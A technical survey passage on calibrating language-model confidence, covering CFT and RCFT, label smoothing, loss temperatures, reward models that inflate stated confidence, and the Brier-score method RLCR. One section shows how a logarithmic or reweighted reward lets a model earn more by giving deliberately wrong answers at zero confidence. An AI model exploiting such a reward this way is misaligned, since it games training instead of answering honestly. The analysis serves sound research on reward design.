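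Xiao and colleagues say in their main text that CFT works by teaching the model domain knowledge, but in their appendix they say that the model learns patterns, not knowledge. The accuracy figures fit the appendix better. Accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points on the calibration sources (from 62% to 64% for Llama), but by 2 to 9 points on ARC-Challenge, which CFT had not trained on. Losing a bias towards certain answer letters would help a model with ARC-Challenge's school science questions, whereas learning new medical facts would hardly help.

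CFT did little harm to the models' behaviour as assistants. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge, the CFT version's answers beat those from before fine-tuning 52% of the time for Llama, 46% for Vicuna, 62% for OLMo and 47% for Mistral. On Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts, win rates changed by at most 0.6 points. Despite OLMo's 62% against its earlier version, its AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4o fell from 24.2% to 22.9%, so differences of this size are probably noise from the judge.

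### Correcting the target as well

RCFT, the regularised version, makes two changes. It also trains the model to predict the words of the question, which Xiao and colleagues expected to teach it more. And because this left the model overconfident, they added a term that pulls its confidence towards its measured accuracy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RCFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{question}} + \lambda\,\bigl\lVert p(x) - \text{conf}_\pi(x)\bigr\rVert^2$$

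Here $\text{conf}_\pi(x)$ is the model's set of probabilities for the four options, $p(x)$ is the corrected set, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the correction. Nobody knows the true $p(x)$, so the algorithm estimates it in two alternating steps, named after the expectation-maximisation method in statistics.

In the E-step, the algorithm runs the current model on all the training questions and sorts them into ten bins by the probability the model gives its top answer. Suppose 1,200 of the 3,000 questions land in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, and one of them has probabilities 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 for A to D.

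In the M-step, the algorithm computes the accuracy in each bin. If the model got 840 of the 1,200 questions right, the accuracy is 0.70, and this becomes the target for the top answer on every question in the bin. The other three options split the remaining 0.30. A squashing function makes their targets nearly equal but preserves their original order, so the targets for the example are about 0.70, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09. The algorithm then trains the model on the whole loss. If this lowers the model's confidence on the example to 0.83, the next E-step puts the question in the bin below, where the accuracy may be different.

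In the example, the correction holds the probability of A near 0.70 whether or not A is right, while the answer loss pushes it towards 1 if A is right and towards 0 if B is. Averaged over the bin, both terms push towards 70%, so the correction matters mainly when the model starts to memorise individual answers. The correction also becomes unreliable at that point, because the algorithm measures accuracy on the training questions. Once the model has memorised the answers to 95% of the questions in a bin, the target for that bin is 0.95.

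Xiao and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for their main results. They also tested other values on the calibration sources, and the results raise doubts about whether the correction works. Each cell gives conf-ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.4$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=1.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.088 (90%) | 0.154 (84%) | 0.090 (83%) | 0.018 (44%) |
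| Vicuna-7B | 0.122 (83%) | 0.162 (73%) | 0.047 (60%) | 0.105 (39%) |
| OLMo 2-7B | 0.100 (88%) | 0.177 (84%) | 0.099 (85%) | 0.004 (49%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.098 (91%) | 0.132 (81%) | 0.098 (83%) | 0.037 (42%) |

At $\lambda=1$, the correction lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points for three of the four models and left their conf-ECE about the same. Only Vicuna became better calibrated, and its accuracy fell by 23 points. At $\lambda=0.4$, the correction made calibration worse for every model. At $\lambda=1.8$, it lowered conf-ECE for all four (only slightly for Vicuna) but greatly reduced their accuracy.

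RCFT's high accuracy also needs explaining. RCFT raised Llama's accuracy on the calibration sources from 62% to 83%, and to 90% without the correction. CFT used the same questions and answers and reached 64%, so the whole difference would have to come from predicting the words of 3,000 questions. On ARC-Challenge, both methods reached 80%. A large gain only on questions from the training sources could mean that some test questions were in the training data, perhaps in slightly different words. That would need checking before anyone relied on the accuracy figures or the calibration errors from the same test.

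### Calibratable and non-calibratable models

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between CFT and RCFT with a theory of two regimes. They define $\pi^*$ as the most accurate model with zero calibration error, and its accuracy, $a^*$, is the threshold between the regimes. A model with accuracy below $a^*$ is calibratable, meaning that it can reach zero calibration error without losing accuracy. A model above $a^*$ is non-calibratable and has to lose accuracy to reach zero calibration error. They place aligned models and CFT models in the calibratable regime and RCFT models in the non-calibratable regime.

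The bounds use a further quantity, the target calibration error (TCE), which is the average distance between a model's probabilities and those of $\pi^*$:

$$\text{calibratable: } 0 \le \text{ECE} \le \text{TCE} \le 2(a^*-a) \qquad \text{non-calibratable: } 0 < \text{ECE} \le \text{TCE} \le 2(a-a^*)$$

With a threshold of 60%, a model with 55% accuracy would have an error between 0 and 0.10, and a model with 70% accuracy would have an error above 0 and at most 0.20.

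The theorem behind the upper bound shows only that some model with accuracy $a$ satisfies it. An overconfident model can have an error far above the bound, and Xiao and colleagues describe such models as not well trained. They also prove that TCE is at least a constant times $|a^*-a|$, but this does not give a lower bound on the calibration error, which can be smaller than TCE. The claim that a non-calibratable model has an error above zero comes only from the definition of $a^*$.

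A more basic objection is that a model can become calibrated without changing any of its answers. The RCFT version of Llama has 83% accuracy. If we sort its answers into bins by confidence and replace the model's confidence in each answer with the accuracy of that answer's bin, accuracy is still 83% and conf-ECE is zero on those questions. On new questions from the same source, only sampling error remains. So a calibrated model with 83% accuracy exists, and the threshold cannot be below 83%. The same argument works for a model of any accuracy, so the non-calibratable regime is empty.

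Relabelling can also remove the classwise error. It groups the questions that received the same four probabilities, then replaces each letter's probability with the share of questions in that group on which the letter was right. The top letter may change, but only to one that is right more often in that group, so accuracy cannot fall.

Xiao and colleagues use this kind of relabelling themselves. The corrected target in their M-step gives the top answer its bin's accuracy, and they show in their appendix that this can preserve the order of the options whenever that accuracy is above 25%. Their theorems also assume a model that can represent any set of probabilities. One such model gives every right answer a probability of 1, so it has perfect accuracy and no calibration error. The threshold under that assumption is therefore 100%.

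The regimes could still describe a limit on what a particular network learns from a particular training procedure. Xiao and colleagues say that the threshold depends on both the network and the procedure, and they leave open how to find it. On this reading, the theory is that fine-tuning for accuracy tends to leave a model overconfident, which may well be true. Even so, the user may not have to choose between accuracy and calibration, because a temperature fitted after fine-tuning might remove much of the error. However, relabelling cannot make the calibration transfer, because it gives the same confidence wherever the logits are the same.

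### Questions the model already knows

Whether training on answers raises or lowers confidence depends on which questions are in the training data. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked the model each question several times before fine-tuning and labelled the question known or unknown according to how often the answers were right. They then built six equal-sized training sets from OpenBookQA, ranging from all unknown to all known, and fine-tuned Llama3-8B on each.

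Calibration got worse on OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and MathQA as the share of known questions grew. Replacing one unknown question in five with a known one was enough to worsen it. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and when they trained all the weights of Llama3-8B.

When the model was trained on known questions, its accuracy on the test set stopped rising after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. By the end, its average confidence was above 85% on both right and wrong answers. When the model was trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the model trained on known questions.

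The derivative from CFT explains both cases. On known questions, the model's accuracy is close to 100% from the start, so confidence minus accuracy is negative and every step raises confidence. On unknown questions, the model's top answer is usually wrong, so training first lowers confidence in that answer. This also suggests that CFT should work when the training data contains many corrections. Llama's data probably did, since it got 38% of Xiao and colleagues' questions wrong. The same procedure would probably make a model more confident if it already answered the questions correctly.

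Leaving out the known questions does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA. Leaving them out may also encourage hallucination. Wang and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on new knowledge can make a model hallucinate.

Their own method, CogCalib, keeps all the data but changes the loss only for known questions. During training, it counts a question as known if the loss on its answer is below a threshold, which it resets at intervals using a small labelled set. For these questions, it adds a term that discourages extreme probabilities, such as label smoothing. The threshold agreed with the repeated-questions test about 99% of the time on multiple-choice data and about 84% on written answers. Adding the term for every question, known or unknown,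 lowered accuracy.

Fine-tuning Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA using CogCalib, with label smoothing as the added term, left a calibration error of 0.025 on that dataset, compared with 0.112 after ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU's psychology questions the error was 0.148, compared with 0.234. Temperature scaling barely helped, lowering the error on OpenBookQA only to 0.099. That is a surprisingly small improvement for a temperature fitted on questions from the same source, so CogCalib's lead over temperature scaling is probably overstated.

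Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on two sets of written answers, fitted a temperature on each, and applied it to other datasets. The two sets were HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and a version of MedMCQA without answer letters. The table shows half of the results.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | No temperature | Temperature | CogCalib with label smoothing |
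|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | OpenBookQA | 0.127 | 0.407 | 0.054 |
| HotpotQA | ARC-Challenge | 0.159 | 0.379 | 0.042 |
| HotpotQA | Law (MMLU) | 0.288 | 0.214 | 0.151 |
| MedMCQA | OpenBookQA | 0.080 | 0.548 | 0.050 |
| MedMCQA | ARC-Challenge | 0.069 | 0.586 | 0.028 |
| MedMCQA | Law (MMLU) | 0.226 | 0.342 | 0.141 |

The temperature increased calibration error in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except law after HotpotQA. The highest error, 0.586, came from a model that answered 74% of the questions correctly, so most of that error must be underconfidence. If all of it is, the model's average confidence was about 15%. The most likely of four options must have at least 25% when they share all the probability, so the temperature was evidently spreading probability over the whole vocabulary. The Kev models failed on 150 options for the same reason. CogCalib has no temperature to carry over,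 and its error was lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Most answers outside multiple-choice exams are longer than a single letter, and for these a model can state its confidence in words or as a number, such as "Confidence: 8" on a scale of 0 to 10. This stated confidence can differ from the token probability. For example, a model can assign 99% probability to an answer and then write that it is 60% sure. Dividing the logits by a temperature changes how much the stated number varies between samples, but it does not turn a stated 90% into a stated 70%.

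Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that preference training can directly inflate stated confidence. They compared two aligned models with their versions from before RLHF or DPO. The earlier versions stated a range of confidences, while the aligned ones mostly chose the top of the scale. They then took responses that people had already ranked in pairs and gave a reward model two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. The reward model consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even when people had rejected that response. Training on such rewards therefore encourages a language model to state high confidence.

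Leng and colleagues propose two repairs, and neither needs labelled answers. PPO-M trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on responses people chose and low confidence on those they rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It strips the confidence statement from the response, gets the reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of past rewards:

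$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If the average reward is 1.0 and a response earns 1.5, stating 90% raises its reward to 1.9 and stating 10% lowers it to 1.1. For a response that earns 0.5, stating 90% lowers the reward to 0.1 and stating 10% raises it to 0.9.

Both methods had lower calibration error than ordinary PPO across six datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, PPO-M lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7. But the formula for PPO-C is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so a model that fully followed this incentive would state 100% whenever it expected to beat the average and 0% otherwise. The reward also measures how much people would like the response, not whether it is right.

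### Rewarding the true probability

A proper scoring rule solves the problem of extremes. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Examples include the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and the negative log-likelihood used in CFT and temperature scaling.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built the Brier score into the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess can therefore only help, and stated confidence makes no difference. Their method, RLCR, has the model reason, answer, discuss what might be wrong with the answer, and state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

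$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The reward is $1-(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $-q^2$ otherwise, so its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and negative otherwise, so the expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability. If $p$ is 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.45 for 50% and 0.40 for 100%. That highest reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

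The logarithmic score lacks this second property when it replaces the Brier score in the reward. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model reports $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward from such an answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

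CFT also uses a logarithmic score, but its loss depends on the probability of the correct letter, whichever letter the model rates most likely. The model therefore cannot get a better score by switching to an easier answer.

Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem with a small prediction task that has five possible outcomes. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so it had no calibration error but also no right answers. The model trained with the Brier score had an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse, and its accuracy was only slightly lower than the Brier version's, at 59.5% against 62.1%.

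*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which presents RLCR as a drop-in replacement for the usual reward, says the Brier score is safe because it is bounded, but the weight on correctness also matters. If a developer halves that weight, an honest model's expected reward is $p^2 - p/2$, so a deliberately wrong answer is again the better choice whenever $p$ is below 0.5. When Damani and colleagues removed the correctness term entirely, their model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and accuracy fell to zero.

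For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed some of the documents needed to answer, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
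|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR kept the accuracy of ordinary training and removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA. The written discussion of doubts contributed less than the reward did. RLCR's error was 0.09 without the discussion, while adding the discussion to the ordinarily trained model lowered that model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also cut the HotpotQA error of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an already aligned model, from 0.38 to 0.09. It helped Qwen3-8B less, leaving an error of 0.23.

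On unfamiliar data, RLCR's error was less than half that of ordinary training, but 0.21 is still high. The separate datasets show where it comes from:

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | Error, ordinary reward | Error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
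| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The ordinarily trained model states nearly 100% confidence on every question, so its calibration error is roughly the share of answers it gets wrong. Damani and colleagues point out that its good result on CommonsenseQA is a coincidence, because the dataset is easy and most answers are correct. RLCR has a milder form of the same fault, since it made the model moderately less confident without teaching it how much harder one dataset is than another. If RLCR's error is all overconfidence on SimpleQA and all underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, its average stated confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%, and about 61% on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 91%.

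Its stated confidence was more informative within a dataset. On CommonsenseQA, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50%, the same as chance, for the ordinarily trained model. Someone with a few hundred labels from the target dataset could keep this ranking and correct the confidence values by replacing each one with the accuracy observed for answers given that value.

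RLCR's results provide little evidence about token probabilities. Damani and colleagues measured these for the ordinarily trained model by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in its answers. The calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.36, as one would expect of a model that settles on its answer while reasoning. But the averaged probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones 72% of the time, slightly more often than RLCR's stated confidences (69%). They were still informative, although they fell in a narrow range near 1. The comparison used raw probabilities, and a temperature fitted on HotpotQA might have corrected much of the error.

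## What a temperature does inside a training loss

Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains a model on the answer letter with the ordinary log-likelihood loss. A developer can also divide the logits by a number $\tau$ inside that loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(z,y) = -\ln \text{softmax}(z/\tau)_y$$

A loss temperature uses the same formula as temperature scaling, but the weights can adapt to it during training, which can reverse its effect. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence when applied to a finished model, but inside the loss it makes the model learn larger logits, so the model is more confident if the temperature is removed at test time.

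### What the model learns

Suppose that the network can produce any logits and has unlimited training data. The loss is lowest when the probabilities inside it equal the true probabilities $p$, so

$$\text{softmax}(z/\tau) = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad z_i = \tau \ln p_i + c$$

where $c$ is a constant that cancels in the softmax. If the user keeps dividing by $\tau$ at test time, the model gives $p$ again, and $\tau$ has made no difference. If the user leaves $\tau$ out, the model gives

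$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{p_i^{\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{\tau}}$$

If the top option in a two-option question has a true probability of 0.8, its odds are 4 to 1. Training with $\tau = 2$ squares those odds to 16 to 1, so the model assigns the option a probability of 0.94. Training with $\tau = 0.5$ takes the square root of the original odds, giving 2 to 1 and a probability of 0.67.

Under these ideal conditions, training with a loss temperature of $\tau$ and then leaving it out when using the model has the same effect as training normally and then applying a temperature of $1/\tau$. Ordinary training already produces calibrated probabilities under these conditions, so this can only make them worse. If ordinary training makes the model overconfident, a loss temperature below 1 could help, but the developer would have to choose its value, and the best value would vary between datasets just as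 a fitted temperature does.

A loss temperature can have other effects only if the logits cannot adapt freely. Using a small network does not ensure this, because an output layer that can double all its weights can reach the same probabilities at $\tau = 2$ as at $\tau = 1$. The logits themselves must be limited. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) describes an image classifier in which each logit is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1. With ten classes and no temperature, the classifier's confidence could never exceed $e/(e+9e^{-1})$, or 45%. The classifier therefore divides the similarities by a temperature that is learned along with the network's weights and kept at test time. At $\tau = 0.1$, the scaled logits can range from −10 to 10, which is enough for near-certainty.

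When training penalizes large weights, the loss temperature $\tau$ also affects the scaled probabilities the model learns. A higher $\tau$ requires larger logits to produce the same scaled probabilities. If the penalty grows with the square of the logits, producing the same scaled probabilities incurs four times the penalty at $\tau = 2$ as at $\tau = 1$, so the scaled probabilities end up flatter.

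### Stopping before the optimum

Once a network has memorised its training questions, the loss keeps pushing the right answers' scaled probabilities towards 1, as in CFT, so the model's confidence depends on when training stops. With two options and a logit gap of $g$, the scaled probability reaches 0.99 when

$$\sigma(g/\tau) = 0.99 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \tau\ln 99 \approx 4.6\,\tau$$

A lower $\tau$ therefore leaves a smaller gap, though the effect is weaker if training stops after a fixed number of steps. The gradient that widens the gap has size $\bigl(1-\sigma(g/\tau)\bigr)/\tau$, so at a lower $\tau$ it starts larger but fades at a smaller gap. The last column below assumes that the gap starts at zero, grows in proportion to this gradient, and is given the time it needs to reach 0.99 at $\tau = 1$.

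| Loss temperature | Gap when scaled probability is 0.99 | Plain confidence at that gap | Plain confidence after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

A low loss temperature limits how overconfident a model becomes when it memorises its training data. It does not ensure the right level of confidence, which depends on the model's accuracy on new questions.

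An aligned model usually starts fine-tuning with gaps that are too large. For a group of questions that the network cannot tell apart, the net push on the top logit is the scaled confidence minus the accuracy, divided by $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$ and 70% accuracy, the push is zero when the scaled confidence is 0.70. The unscaled confidence is then only 0.60, so training has overcorrected.

### Label smoothing, focal loss and the confidence penalty

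Other changes to the loss also make probabilities less extreme. Below, $q$ denotes the model's probabilities, $y$ the right answer and $K$ the number of options.

Label smoothing changes the target. Instead of aiming for 100% on the right answer, it moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the target to an even split over all the options:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\ln q_y - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln q_i, \qquad \text{lowest at } q_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

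With four options and label smoothing of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an answer that is always right gets a probability of 92.5% and each of the others gets 2.5%. Their logits then differ by 3.6, and further training does not widen that gap, whereas a temperature in the loss sets no limit on it.

Focal loss gives less weight to answers the model already gets right with high confidence:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-q_y)^{\gamma}\ln q_y$$

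With $\gamma = 2$, a right answer at 90% counts for a hundredth of its usual loss. If there are two options and $q$ is the probability of the top one, the optimum satisfies

$$p\,\phi(q) = (1-p)\,\phi(1-q), \qquad \phi(q) = \frac{(1-q)^{\gamma}}{q} - \gamma(1-q)^{\gamma-1}\ln q$$

This flattens the probabilities but does not cap them. An answer that is always right still moves towards 100%, only more slowly.

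The confidence penalty, or entropy penalty, rewards the model for spreading its probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln q_y - \alpha H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

For two options the optimum satisfies $q + \alpha\,q(1-q)\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = p$. The table shows what each loss teaches a model that can fit the data perfectly:

| True probability | Loss temperature 0.5, left out at test | Label smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | Confidence penalty, $\alpha=0.5$ |
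|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Each of these losses makes an otherwise calibrated model underconfident. They can improve calibration only if ordinary training would make the model overconfident and their strength roughly matches that overconfidence. *h-calibration* (2025) similarly objects that training methods which raise entropy or penalise confidence lack a direct theoretical link to measures of miscalibration. It adds that, unlike temperature scaling, they require retraining.

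The strength also determines whether a test of such a loss is informative. Jin and colleagues tried a confidence penalty on their four aligned models, with weights of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$. With two options, the larger weight shifts the optimum for a true probability of 0.8 by only about 0.000002, so the experiment was almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning. On questions from the training sources, conf-ECE after training was between 0.21 and 0.27, higher than before training for three of the four models. The experiment cannot support their conclusion that no fixed penalty weight can match their own method, because weights thousands of times larger might have worked.

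### Label smoothing in language-model fine-tuning

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) report the most extensive test on language models in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*. They fine-tuned three base models on three instruction datasets, without smoothing ($\varepsilon = 0$) and with it ($\varepsilon = 0.1$). They tested the results on MMLU, ARC-Easy (simpler school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text), with five worked examples in each prompt. The table gives the calibration errors on MMLU without and with smoothing.

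| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 mixture | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the calibration error in all 27 comparisons across the three tests, and accuracy changed by about one point at most. One comparison is doubtful because the HellaSwag results after training on Alpaca are identical to the last digit for Mistral and Gemma, which looks like a copying error.

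These results are encouraging for transfer because the models were trained on written instructions and tested on exams, the same change of task that made Jin and colleagues' Alpaca temperatures fail. The experiment shows that label smoothing can prevent overconfidence during supervised fine-tuning of base models. It did not test whether smoothing can repair a model after RLHF or DPO, since the models had no preference training. The main comparison also does not include a fitted temperature.

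The smoothed target cannot explain the improvement by itself. Instruction tuning spreads the smoothing over the whole vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for LLaMA 3. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each wrong token gets a target of less than one in a million. If the model learned these targets exactly for an answer letter, its confidence after renormalising over the four letters would still be above 99.999%. The benefit must therefore arise before the model reaches the target. A plausible mechanism is that once the top token's probability passes 90%, the loss pushes its logit down, which narrows its lead over every other token, including the other letters.

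Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They cite a bound by Oh and colleagues (2024) on calibration under a change of data. The bound is tighter when the network's internal features are more varied. Fine-tuning tends to make features less varied, and Huang and colleagues argue that smoothing counteracts this. The bound assumes that pairs of features follow a Gaussian distribution and that each feature has the same distribution in both datasets, so it is at best a rough guide to a language model.

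When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3 models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters on the same data, label smoothing helped the smaller models less. They explain this by a limit on the length of the logit vector, which is at most a constant times $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the hidden size (how many numbers the model passes to its output layer for each token). This limits how far the top token's logit can exceed the others. A model with a small hidden size and a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become very confident, and label smoothing cannot help a model that isn't overconfident.

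Hidden size should matter more than vocabulary size. To give one token 99% when all the others are equally likely, its logit must exceed theirs by 15.0 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and by 17.0 with 256,000, an increase of about 14%. Doubling the hidden size raises the ceiling by 41%. The theorem gives only a limit, not an estimate of how close real models come to it.

Gemma2-2B does not fit the theory well. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma 2's softcapping, which squeezes large logits towards a fixed limit and, they say, allows small models to become overconfident. But a limit on the logits would normally make near-certainty harder to reach. A simpler explanation is that Gemma2-2B had the most overconfidence to remove, with an error of about 0.34 before smoothing.

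Smoothing can also take much more memory. It needs the logits of the whole vocabulary, but some memory-efficient implementations of the ordinary loss avoid storing them all and often do not support smoothing. For 8,192 tokens on Gemma2-2B, a standard implementation with smoothing used 28 gigabytes. Huang and colleagues wrote a version that needs about 1.2 gigabytes.

Label smoothing did much worse on models that had already been aligned. Jin and colleagues applied a variant of it to their four models, using multiple-choice questions. On new questions from the same sources, the resulting conf-ECE was 0.050 for Llama, 0.065 for Vicuna, 0.051 for OLMo and 0.190 for Mistral. Fitted temperatures gave a lower conf-ECE for every model except OLMo. The smoothed models also lost 14 to 16 points of average accuracy on five standard benchmarks.

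Their variant has a flaw that ordinary label smoothing does not. It sorts questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy $a$ in each bin, and gives the right answer a target of $a$, with the rest divided equally among the other options. Suppose $a$ is 0.70 and there are four options. The model's top answer then gets a target of 0.70 when it is right and 0.10 when it is wrong. Its average target is $0.7\times0.7 + 0.3\times0.1 = 0.52$, so a model that learns these targets will be 52% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. RCFT avoids this by using the bin's accuracy as the top answer's target whether or not that answer is right.

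Jin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA. They sampled 20 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured confidence as the share of samples in the chosen answer's group. The calibration error ranged from 0.30 for OLMo to 1.00 for Vicuna. An error of 1.00 is possible only if the model gives the same wrong answer in all 20 samples for every question. Training had evidently destroyed Vicuna's ability to answer, so this failed run is not a useful measurement of how smoothing affects calibration.

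### One multiplier and one offset per class

A single loss temperature treats all options alike. A more general loss gives each option $c$ its own multiplier $\Delta_c$ and offset $\iota_c$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\frac{e^{\Delta_y z_y + \iota_y}}{\sum_c e^{\Delta_c z_c + \iota_c}}$$

An ordinary loss temperature sets every multiplier to $1/\tau$ and every offset to zero. In a language model, the options can be all the tokens in the vocabulary, so there may be more than 200,000 of these numbers.

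The offsets come from work on imbalanced data. In one collection of snake photographs, the most common species has 6,472 pictures and the rarest has 5, so a classifier can do well on average by ignoring the rare ones. A standard remedy uses each class's share of the training examples, $\pi_c$. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains it with Bayes' rule, which makes a class's probability proportional to its frequency times how well the class fits the input. Subtracting $\ln \pi_c$ from a trained classifier's logits removes the frequency and leaves the fit.

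The same correction can be made inside the loss, with $\iota_c = \ln \pi_c$ during training and no offset at test time. Suppose 90% of the examples belong to class A and 10% to class B, and an input fits both equally well. Its true probabilities in the training data are 0.9 and 0.1. The offsets already account for that difference, so the network learns equal logits and assigns 50% to each class at test time. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives both versions and treats them as interchangeable. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) credits the loss to Menon and colleagues (2021) and notes that others call it Balanced Softmax.

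The resulting probabilities are right for a population in which every class is equally common, but not for one that resembles the training data. Even when classes are equally common, a network that has not learned the class frequencies exactly can still favor some classes. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) corrects this by dividing each probability by the model's average prediction for that class, which raised the accuracy of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points on two image datasets.

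In *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) combined the offsets with multipliers, which Ye and colleagues had proposed in 2020 as class-dependent temperatures. They called the result the vector-scaling loss, after the correction that Guo and colleagues apply to finished models. They also multiplied each class's loss by its own weight.

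Their main theorem is about a two-class linear classifier that keeps training after it has stopped making mistakes on the training data. Only the ratio of the multipliers then affects where the boundary between the classes ends up. This is because the loss on a correct answer with margin $m$ (the distance by which its score clears the boundary) is approximately $e^{\iota - \Delta m}$. If the multiplier is 1, an offset of 2 raises the margin needed for the same loss by 2, which matters when margins are around 3 but is negligible when they are around 300. Halving a class's multiplier, however, doubles the margin it needs for the same loss, no matter how large the margins become.

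Multipliers can slow learning of the rare class at the start of training, when all the logits are zero, because a class with half the multiplier then has half the influence on the weights. Offsets can compensate for this, so Kini and colleagues use both.

One experiment used 100 artificial examples, about a tenth of them from the rare class. Once the classifier had enough features to separate the training examples perfectly, multipliers gave a lower error than offsets, averaged over the two classes. The other benchmarks were also imbalanced classification problems. None of these experiments measured calibration or involved language models, and the theorem may not apply to a short fine-tuning run that still leaves training errors. AutoBalance (Li et al., 2021) chooses the multipliers and offsets automatically.

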